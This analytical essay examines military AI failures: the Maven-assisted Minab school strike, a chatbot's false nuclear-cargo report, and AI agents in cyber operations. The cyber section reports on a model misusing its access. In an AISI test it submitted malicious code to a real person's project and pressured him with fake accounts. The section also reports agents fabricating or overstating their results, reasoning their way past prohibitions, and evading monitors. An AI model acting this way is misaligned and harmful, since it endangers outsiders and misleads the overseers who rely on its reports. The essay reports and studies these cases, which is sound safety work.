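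American doctrine also includes an optional check, called "target vetting", on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the review included vetting.

Albergotti's sources described a further check in the last day or two before a strike, when reviewers look over the targets again and send anything odd to computer-vision software that compares satellite images from different dates. The sources did not know whether anyone had requested this comparison at Minab. It might well have revealed the new wall and entrance. But a reviewer had to suspect something before requesting it, so it was least useful for a record that everyone trusted.

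Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the staff working on civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No one on that team reviewed the Minab site. The rules did not require such a review, and each member of a ten-person team would have had more than 100 targets to examine, so even the original team might not have found the school.

Hegseth's cuts also stopped the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from updating the military's no-strike lists, which record protected sites such as schools, hospitals and mosques. Wes Bryant, who had worked at the center, told the Associated Press that the military's list was already well known to be out of date.

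Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. If he is right, the skills needed to check Maven's output were already scarce when the military began to rely on it.

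### The strike and the number of dead

That morning, staff at the school heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and called parents to collect their children. The Associated Press reported that one father took his son away and heard the explosions about ten minutes later. It also found that the attack hit at least five buildings in the compound. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles struck the school, while Just Security counts three missiles on the whole compound. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American missile that Iran does not possess.

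The best-documented death toll comes from Airwars, which has identified 157 of the dead: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff. Airwars estimates the total at 157 to 168. The UN mission also reported 157 dead, including 123 children, though its count may rest partly on the same names. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

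Iranian state media also settled on 168, and the national football team wore that number on pins when it arrived for the World Cup. But Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, and CNN cited state media for a count of 182 (168 children and 14 teachers). The figure of 182 may come from mistaking the total of 168 for the number of children, since Airwars found far fewer children among the dead. O'Connor gives a lower total of 156, including 120 children. Outside investigators could not visit the site, and Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war.

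The US government has not accepted responsibility. President Trump first suggested that Iran was to blame and later said that nobody might ever establish what happened. But Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had achieved nothing for human rights.

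Officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's investigation had been practically complete for months, but in October Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. In 2021, by contrast, the Pentagon took less than a month to explain and accept responsibility for a strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul. The investigators examined computer logs that may show what Maven displayed about the school, so the delay also leaves the role of AI unsettled.

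### What staff expected Maven to notice

Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel had placed too much confidence in Maven, expecting it to detect outdated intelligence or contradictions in the information about a target. If that expectation led them to check less carefully, they made an error of omission by treating the absence of a warning from Maven as evidence that the record was sound.

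Palantir replied that the quality of the data and the detection of flaws in the intelligence were not its responsibility. It added that nothing so far pointed to its software as the cause. People familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is responsible for data quality. They added that users can come to expect more of a system than its contract promises.

Palantir's reply, which described what the company had agreed to supply, is compatible with the officials' account of what users believed. It even supports that account, because if Maven was never meant to find bad intelligence, the people who relied on it to do so were mistaken.

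Their mistake is understandable, because a platform with more than 150 data inputs looks as if it should detect conflicts between them. But software can't compare a record with a note it never receives, and it is not publicly known whether Maven had access to the tool containing the 2019 note. It is also unclear how widely the belief was held, since "some personnel" could mean a few analysts or the officers who approved the whole list.

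CNN's report complicates this explanation, because commanders who dismissed alerts about old intelligence knew, or could have known, that it was old. They may not have been the people who trusted Maven. Or they may have dismissed the alerts because they assumed that a later stage, perhaps Maven itself, would catch any serious problem. In the second case, over-trust did more damage than Bloomberg's account suggests, because it led commanders to dismiss correct warnings.

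### Whether to blame people or AI

Officials who spoke to The New York Times in March thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and attributed it to a human mistake common in war. Albergotti's sources agreed, and blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs for missing the changes or failing to add the school to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

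The argument is plausible, but it compares hurried people with software that nobody is known to have used for this purpose. A language model might have found the school if asked to search the web for the site, but if asked to summarise the site's military record, it would probably have repeated that the site was an IRGC facility. Both articles appeared six months before Bloomberg reported what staff had expected of Maven. TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'* reports that Craig Jones of Newcastle University warned at that stage that nobody could rule out an AI system having misidentified the school. The later reporting has not confirmed that one did.

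David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, likewise told a conference in October that "it was a human that decided, and it was helped by AI with targeting," as quoted in NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*. Petraeus presented this as his belief, and he was probably right, since Bloomberg also described Maven as informing a human decision. But this does not explain why the person who approved the strike thought the school was a base.

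Petraeus went on to favour machines that would decide by very specific criteria set by people. Such a machine would still have struck the school if its criteria had included an IRGC label in the target database.

The evidence so far suggests that a wrong record passed through a system people trusted. No neural network is known to have classified the school as a base, so Maven's accuracy at recognising objects does little to explain the Minab strike. Some staff apparently misunderstood which checks the platform performed. Palantir or the Pentagon could have told them this in a sentence, without explaining how any model worked.

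The computer logs could change this judgement. If they show that a language model summarised the site's file and left out the age of the intelligence, or that Maven ranked the site highly for reasons staff could not see, then opacity played a larger part in the disaster.

Even if Maven processed the record as designed, it may have contributed to the school strike by making so many strikes possible. Suppose that 1% of the records in a target database are wrong and that nobody catches the errors. On average, a campaign of 100 strikes would then hit one wrong site, and a campaign of 1,000 would hit ten. To keep the number of mistakes the same in the larger campaign, the military would have needed more accurate records. The Trump administration, however, ordered the overwhelming opening assault and left so little time to prepare it.

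### Using more AI to check the intelligence

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a later Bloomberg report. The military has also added more open-source intelligence and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Some targeting experts want software that also compares targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps.

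These checks address the weakness at Minab, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it does not show how many errors they miss. If ten of 1,000 target records were wrong, and the new software caught eight of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the sound ones, analysts would receive about 58 warnings, eight of them correct. They could examine 58 sites far more carefully than 1,000, so the software would be worth having. But two wrong records would remain among the 942 it did not flag.

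Staff might then give those 942 sites less attention than before. The belief that Maven would catch stale intelligence was apparently false in February but is now partly true, so people may find it harder to remember the exceptions. Central Command could guard against this by having analysts examine a random sample of unflagged targets, which would also show how often the software fails.

Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a wrong record and nobody changes the original entry, anyone who uses the database without Maven will still see the old label. The 2019 note went unused for much the same reason, because the analyst's discovery never reached the system that contained the error.

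### Counting strikes instead of results

An accurate database would probably have spared the school, but American leaders could not have learned from it whether striking 13,000 targets would win the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He said the targeting systems mainly generate as many valuable military targets as possible. They do not assess whether hitting more targets faster brings strategic success.

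Events since February give this criticism some support. In March, Cooper praised AI for helping leaders make decisions faster than the enemy could react. By July he had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Yet in November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz remained effectively blockaded.

Cooper instead judges success by military objectives, which he maintains the United States achieved in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. Speed also had benefits that a count of strikes leaves out. Brennan reports the head of Air Force Special Operations Command as saying that AI cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Getting that intelligence sooner could well save the life of a pilot approaching a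 missile battery.

Feldstein's claim about what leaders believed is also hard to prove from the outside, because leaders can praise fast decisions without thinking that they win wars. The confusion he describes is not new. O'Connor compares Cooper's shortage of targets to remarks by an American general during the Korean War and a defence secretary during the war in Afghanistan, neither of whom had Maven. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, similarly treats Iran as another failure of strategic air power, this time involving AI. Software like Maven probably did not create the habit of counting targets, but it makes the count rise faster and so can make a campaign look more successful than it is.

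Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. This concerns him more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that went unchallenged, and AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error. The Minab record closely fits his description. He added that militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

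People outside the military have sometimes done the sort of check that Lewis wants, but late. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published for Airwars in November 2026, analyzed early experiments with military AI in Somalia. Civilian harm had increased when the technology arrived, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The increase alone does not prove that AI was the cause, because the number and kind of strikes can change when new tools are introduced.

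## The chatbot report that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship, 2026

In spring 2026, during the same war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report identified its cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme. The identification came from an AI chatbot and was false, but officials discovered this only when military aircraft were already in the air. The language model had produced a new error, whereas the false information at Minab was an old database entry that had once been correct. The model's error reached commanders in a report that looked like any other.

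Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* on 18 September, citing four anonymous people familiar with the episode. Many other outlets repeated it, but they relied on CNN and so do not confirm it independently. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters that supplied the original intelligence, answered CNN's questions. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* quotes a defence official who neither confirmed nor denied the story, declining to discuss specific intelligence reports but saying the department was committed to "rigorous verification".

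### What CNN's sources described

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command, which oversees the US military's commando forces. The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and generated the finding that the ship was carrying nuclear-weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated across the military.

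Armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) and Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* attribute the account of these preparations to two of the four sources. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) attributes it to all four, but two is probably right.

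CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. It also did not say where the ship was bound, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* mentions the Pentagon's own platform, GenAI.mil, but has no evidence that the analyst used it.

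Summaries of CNN's article differ on how the chatbot got the secret material, a detail that could help identify the tool. In Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined public information with signals intelligence "in government holdings", which suggests that it had access to a classified network. In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst fed it the material. If the analyst typed secrets into a public chatbot, that was a security breach as well as an analytic error. The type of tool may have mattered less for accuracy, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

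### How a chatbot can misidentify a cargo

A language model writes an answer one token, or small piece of text, at a time. It takes the question and any attached documents as input and calculates a score for every token that could come next. It converts these scores into probabilities with the same formula that an image recogniser uses for its confidence figures. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers train the model on a huge amount of existing writing, and then on examples of good answers and ratings of answer quality.

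The model generates a sentence without checking it against the cargo in the hold. If it gives the word "centrifuge" a probability of 90%, that number measures how well the word fits the preceding text, not how likely the ship is to be carrying a centrifuge. The same calculation produces true and false sentences, so they read equally smoothly.

Manifests are easy to misread because they describe goods briefly. Suppose one listed vacuum pumps and aluminium tubes, which both ordinary factories and uranium-enrichment plants buy. If the model had also been given documents about Iran's nuclear purchases, it would be more likely to produce an answer about a nuclear programme, even if nothing connected those purchases with this ship. The model could also have reached a false conclusion from authentic documents by combining an intercept about one company with a manifest from another company with a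 similar name.

The wording of the question could also have contributed, since language models tend to go along with a user's suggestion. An analyst who asks whether a cargo could have nuclear uses may get a different answer from one who asks what the cargo is. CNN's sources did not describe the question or the chatbot's exact answer, so nobody outside the government can tell which of these mechanisms was involved.

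People make similar mistakes without a chatbot. In 2002 most US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges, when the tubes were for artillery rockets. But the classified assessment recorded the dissent of specialists at the Energy Department, so a careful reader could at least see that the judgment was disputed.

### How often models guess

Some models are much more likely than others to guess when they lack the answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The firm takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and counts how often the model guessed instead of declining to answer.

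The firm calls this figure the "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. A rate of 60% would not mean that 60% of a model's answers are false, because the measure leaves out every question the model got right. If *a* is the share of questions a model answers correctly and *h* is its hallucination rate, then:

share of its answers that are right = *a* ÷ [*a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*]

Two models with very different hallucination rates can be equally reliable when they do answer. If a model can answer 80% of an analyst's questions correctly and guesses on 60% of the rest, about 87% of the answers it gives will be right. The same is true of a model that can answer only 40% correctly but guesses on just 10% of the rest. However, the second model declines to answer more than half the questions, while the first declines only 8%.

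The test only partly resembles intelligence work. Its questions have known answers, but analysts often ask about things nobody on the American side knows. The ship analyst's chatbot also had documents to work from, and a model that rarely guesses at facts can still misread a manifest.

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* associates false results particularly with older, cheaper chatbots. Newer models may make fewer errors overall, since stronger models have fewer gaps in their knowledge, but they won't necessarily indicate when a question falls into one of the remaining gaps.

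### How the standard format hid the chatbot's role

People using a chatbot have some reasons for caution. They can see the question above the answer, they know that a machine wrote the answer, and it may include words such as "possibly". Commanders who received the finished report instead saw a familiar format, which Ynet says military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable.

It is not known whether the chatbot's first answer expressed any doubt. If it did, the second use of AI could easily have removed it. A model that turns notes into an intelligence report produces the kind of sentences such reports usually contain, and it does not check the notes against the manifest unless instructed to. It might change "could have nuclear uses" to "nuclear-related components," and the analyst would notice only by comparing the two versions closely.

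Before chatbots, a report's format was weak evidence of its quality, because a trained person had to spend time writing it and would usually think about the evidence along the way. A chatbot can produce the same format in seconds, but readers who had learned over many years to trust that format had no obvious reason to stop.

Mixing open and secret sources may also have made the finding look better supported than it was. If the intercepts only influenced how the chatbot interpreted the manifest, the manifest was still the only evidence of what was on board. The KGB's London office created a similar impression in 1984 when it sent Moscow a newspaper story as a top-priority cable.

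If the analyst believed the chatbot, that was an error of commission. The commanders' mistake was different, because they apparently did not know they were relying on a machine. A commander who deeply distrusted chatbots could have made the same decision, since the document gave no reason to apply that distrust. A line stating that a chatbot had identified the cargo probably would have helped, but an explanation of the model's calculations would not have helped much.

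It is less clear why the analyst did not catch the error. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that nobody has established whether the analyst knew the chatbot had misinterpreted the material, or what checks came before the report went out. Several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny, though none of the accounts gives this analyst's age. Some intelligence officials also blamed pressure to produce reports faster. US intelligence had some warning, since Fortune (2024) had found its officials acutely aware of how young the technology was.

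One source told CNN that hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Nobody has published a count, and a count would probably miss many. Officials examined the ship report closely because an armed operation depended on it. A false statement in a report that leads to no operation could stay in the files, where another analyst's chatbot might later retrieve it and use it as a source.

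### Whether intelligence standards cover AI-written text

US intelligence agencies already have rules that address much of this, developed partly in response to the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, explain their uncertainty, and distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. They must also consider alternative explanations, such as, in this case, an ordinary factory waiting for its pumps.

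The directive assigns percentages to words of probability. "Likely" means a 55% to 80% chance, and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. An analyst may separately state a level of confidence, which reflects the quality of the evidence and reasoning. An analyst can judge an event likely on thin evidence, so the directive forbids stating a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence.

These rules depend on somebody weighing the evidence before choosing the words. A language model can write "very likely" or "high confidence" because such phrases are common in intelligence reports, even when nobody has made the judgement they are meant to express. The text would then use the directive's vocabulary correctly without indicating how likely the claim is to be true.

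A companion rule, Directive 206 (2015), requires analytic reports to cite and describe their sources. The ship report could have met this requirement by citing a real manifest and real intercepts. A citation shows where the material came from, but a reader still has to check the source to see whether it supports the claim.

Both directives predate modern chatbots, and neither covers how analysts should disclose or check chatbot-written text. In principle they still apply, because their requirements are for the finished product, whatever tool the analyst used. Using a chatbot to identify a cargo could also reasonably be called a method, which Directive 203 would require the analyst to explain. But the directives are meant for analytic reports, and it is unclear whether the ship report was one or a basic report of collected information, which falls under different rules.

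Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety rules, and that there is no single standard for verifying the tools' output. This is compatible with Directive 203, because an analyst may have a clear duty to be accurate and still have no instructions for checking a chatbot's answer.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate the aborted operation and the Minab strike. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they wrote that standards should ensure "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard could achieve this, just as none has kept human errors out of intelligence. A more practical rule would require a person to trace every claim that could justify the use of force to the passage that supports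 it, which for the ship meant reading a manifest.

Labels could help if they specify how AI was used. More than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used GenAI.mil within about five months, as the department pushed AI tools on its staff, so a general label such as "produced with AI" might soon appear on most documents and lose its meaning. NGA's label for fully automated reports would not have applied to this one, because a person had worked on it. A useful label here would show whether AI was used to format the text or to determine what the cargo was.

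### The check that stopped the operation

Rechecking the underlying intelligence exposed the mistake, which suggests that the error entered after that intelligence was collected. Officers caught the NORAD chip fault of June 1980 similarly, by checking the sensor data. At Minab, by contrast, the military's own record was wrong, so rereading it would have turned up the same false label.

CNN does not say why officials checked the report. The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts", whom the other summaries do not mention. If a rule requires such a review before every boarding, at least one safeguard worked, although late. If one official happened to find the claim odd, the outcome depended on luck, and the next false report might get through.

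The commanders also had far more time than the Patriot and Vincennes crews, who had to decide within minutes. A cargo ship takes days to cross a sea, and parts for a nuclear weapons programme pose no immediate danger. Unless the ship was close to port, officials could probably have asked for the evidence before launching any aircraft.

### Whether it "almost started a war"

The phrase comes from an anonymous source. The Indian Express and TechRadar attribute it to a different person from the one who called the intelligence "entirely false", but most summaries, including Știrile ProTV's close translation, *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, attribute both remarks to the same person. Either way, it is one person's opinion of what might have happened. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that two members of Congress,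 Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, made nearly as strong a claim in a letter to President Trump, writing that the incident "could have easily precipitated a war with China".

Commanders would still have had to go through with the boarding, and it would have had to cause deaths or serious damage, or otherwise provoke Beijing. China would have had to respond with force instead of a protest. Both governments would then have had to keep escalating when either could have stopped.

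Suppose the boarding had a 90% chance of going ahead and, if it did, a 10% chance of causing deaths. Suppose also that China had a 20% chance of answering deaths with force, and that such a clash had a 20% chance of becoming a war. The chance of war by this route would then be 0.36%, or about 1 in 280. The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out other routes to war, such as a forceful Chinese response to a bloodless boarding. It shows only that a sequence of plausible steps can be unlikely as a whole.

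Past confrontations support some scepticism. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical-weapons ingredients to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea under American surveillance before an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none of the chemicals. China was furious, but no fighting followed. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy spy plane over the South China Sea, killing the Chinese pilot. China held the two dozen American crew members for nearly two weeks, according to The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017). The two governments settled the matter without further violence.

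Neither precedent matches 2026 exactly. China agreed to the Yinhe's inspection, which took place in port, and both sides could treat the 2001 collision as an accident. Armed Americans boarding a Chinese ship would have been a deliberate act, in a region where the United States was already fighting a war. It is not publicly known whether any Chinese warships were nearby.

The Maritime Executive's judgement that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident is easier to defend than the claim about war. China reacted mildly to the news. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted a scholar at Fudan University who warned against putting speed before verification. But no boarding had taken place, so this reaction is weak evidence of how China would have responded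 to one, especially if a sailor had died.

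## AI agents in cyber operations that act or report differently from what their operators expect

The chatbot in the ship case produced a false claim, but people prepared the operation that followed. An AI agent is a language model that can also take actions, because software runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, the software carries it out, and the result goes into the model's next input. This can continue for hours without anyone watching each step.

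Armed forces reveal little about how they use AI agents to break into or defend computers. The best public evidence comes from a spying campaign that an AI company detected and a British government test that went wrong.

### What is different about cyber operations

Software can attack computers faster than a person can approve each step, so operators tend to approve a whole stage at once. They also have trouble checking the result. A satellite can photograph bomb damage, but a break-in may leave nothing an outsider can see, so the operators rely on the software that carried out the attack to report whether it succeeded.

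It is often hard to tell who is responsible for a cyberattack. Hackers send traffic through computers they have taken over in other countries, so an IP address identifies the last machine in the chain, not the attacker. They can also plant false clues. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained signs of North Korean authorship, but US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

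The damage can also spread to people who have nothing to do with the target. In 2012, NSA hackers reportedly tried to plant spying software in a major Syrian router, disabled it by mistake, and caused an internet blackout. An intelligence officer told this story to Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor, and the security expert Bruce Schneier highlights it in *New Snowden Interview in Wired*. Reason's *New Snowden Profile in Wired Reveals New NSA Secrets Like 'MonsterMind'* recalls that many people assumed the Syrian government was responsible. The story is hearsay, but if it is true, they blamed the wrong government for a human error at the NSA.

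### The agent that overstated its findings

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

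Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as moving from scanning a network to breaking in. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the findings and deciding what to steal. A person could not retrace hours of work in that time, so these decisions depended heavily on Claude's account.

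That account was often wrong. Anthropic found that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. These were hallucinations, like the false cargo report, but they were about the agent's own work. Anthropic concluded that the operators had to check every claimed result carefully, which it considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

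Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. An operator can check a password by trying it. It takes more knowledge to recognise that a supposedly secret document is already public. If an agent wrongly reports that a database contains nothing of value, the operator has little reason to look again. Anthropic's examples are all false claims of success, the errors operators were most likely to discover.

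Anthropic could see how the group used Claude but not what the operators thought, and it published no error rates. The evidence shows that the agent gave its operators false reports, but not how long they believed them. The group still broke into some targets despite the errors. Such errors could matter more to a government that passed the reports to its leaders, who might go into a crisis counting on access to an enemy network that their hackers did not have.

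An operator who learns only that an agent completed its task may wrongly assume it did so in the intended way. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### A test that reached real people

Later that month, AISI had a more serious problem during a routine test. Its staff gave agents a practice network and a challenge to solve, such as retrieving protected data. They ran the test 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of those runs.

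Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the company restricts to selected partners, accounted for 17 of the 19. Those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by the intended methods, then noticed that a machine on the practice network regularly contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It wrongly treated an unrelated project there as part of the target, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). The model submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm,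 but thought that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI noticed them on 28 July, when a general security monitor flagged unusual data leaving one of its systems, and stopped all the runs within an hour.

AISI's staff had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had not expected them to use it against people. The staff had accepted this risk with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider it quickly enough. They also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible within the rules. This may have pushed the model towards other methods, but the model acted the same way in some runs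 with correct instructions.

The testers had also turned off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. AISI accepts that its design choices helped make the agents' actions possible, and points out that the public cannot use the models in this configuration. But a military unit attacking a foreign network would probably want internet access and a model that does not refuse to hack, so in these respects the test resembles military use more than ordinary use.

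### Why correcting the model did not stop it

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study for AISI, recreated the attack in a simulation. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its full history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

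After about four additions, the model usually wrote in its answers that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 could have attacked even after correctly answering a commander's questions about the limits of its mission, which would be a reasonable way to check an agent. Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they stated that attacking would harm real people.

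The researchers could read the model's written reasoning, so opacity in the usual sense does not explain the problem well. But the model's arguments were often bad. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the GitHub project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. In the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

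Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model favoured conclusions that allowed it to continue. They suspect that rewarding the model for completing tasks during training caused this, but they had little information about the training and describe their evidence as indirect.

Infobae reports that in Anthropic's own replays, adding a warning about harm to real people before the attack began reduced the chance that Mythos 5 would start it from 83% to 13%. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, or 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic attributes this to "momentum", meaning that the model's own progress notes made the plan look as if someone had already validated it.

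The two sets of results are fairly consistent. Facts about the maintainer had almost no effect late in the process, but an early warning or an outright prohibition had a large effect. The lesson for operators is to state the limits at the start and have a way to shut the agent down, because better information halfway through may not be enough. Even the prohibition failed in 12% of samples, which is far too often for a limit that protects civilians.

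AISI also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the July attack was an isolated case. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other models in 0% to 8%. Anthropic's newer models did so in 1% or less, but they were also much more likely to recognise that they were in a safety test, so they might behave worse in a real operation. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly noted in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated.

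A low score can also come from a lack of ability. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but the reasons it gave for stopping were mostly practical obstacles rather than concern about harm to others. A military buyer who saw only its score of 0% could easily mistake it for a sign of restraint.

### What operators can miss

Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the July behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Its own tests give some reason to doubt this. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

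In these cases the models had better reason to treat their targets as simulated, because their instructions were false. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It did not find the fourth, from January 2026, until August, in a set of transcripts the first search had missed, so for months it was wrong about what its own agent could reach. A much broader search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

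An agent's bad reasoning can also mislead the people or software monitoring it. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of Anthropic's incidents, an automated monitor reviewing the transcripts afterwards would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning appeared to justify its actions. A monitor that compares an agent's actions with a list of permitted targets avoids this problem if the list is correct.

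AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By October it had tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These measures are meant to limit the damage even if a model doesn't follow its instructions. They are harder to apply to a real cyber operation, where the agent has to reach someone else's network to be useful.

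### MonsterMind and the forged origin

A system that stays within its instructions can still attack the wrong people if it misidentifies an attacker. In 2014 Edward Snowden told the journalist James Bamford about an NSA project called MonsterMind. Wired's *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously* (2014) describes algorithms that would search records of internet traffic for signs of a foreign attack and instantly neutralise any attack they found. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, MonsterMind could also have retaliated without human involvement.

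Snowden is the main public source on MonsterMind, and he gave few details. It is not publicly known whether the NSA finished the project or ever allowed it to retaliate, so it is useful here only as a hypothetical example.

Snowden worried that attackers could disguise their origin by going through other countries (The Moscow Times, 2014). His example was someone in China who makes an attack appear to come from Russia, so that the United States hits a Russian hospital. Suppose the attacker has taken over a computer in that hospital and uses it against an American power company. The American system traces the traffic to Russia, blocks it and disables the hospital's computer. Russia now has good evidence of a real American attack, though it did not start the exchange. If Russia has a similar system, that system might respond before an official in either country has read a report.

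The attacker may not need to forge anything. Many attacks use large numbers of computers hijacked without their owners' knowledge, so a counter-attack on the machines sending the traffic would mostly hit other victims.

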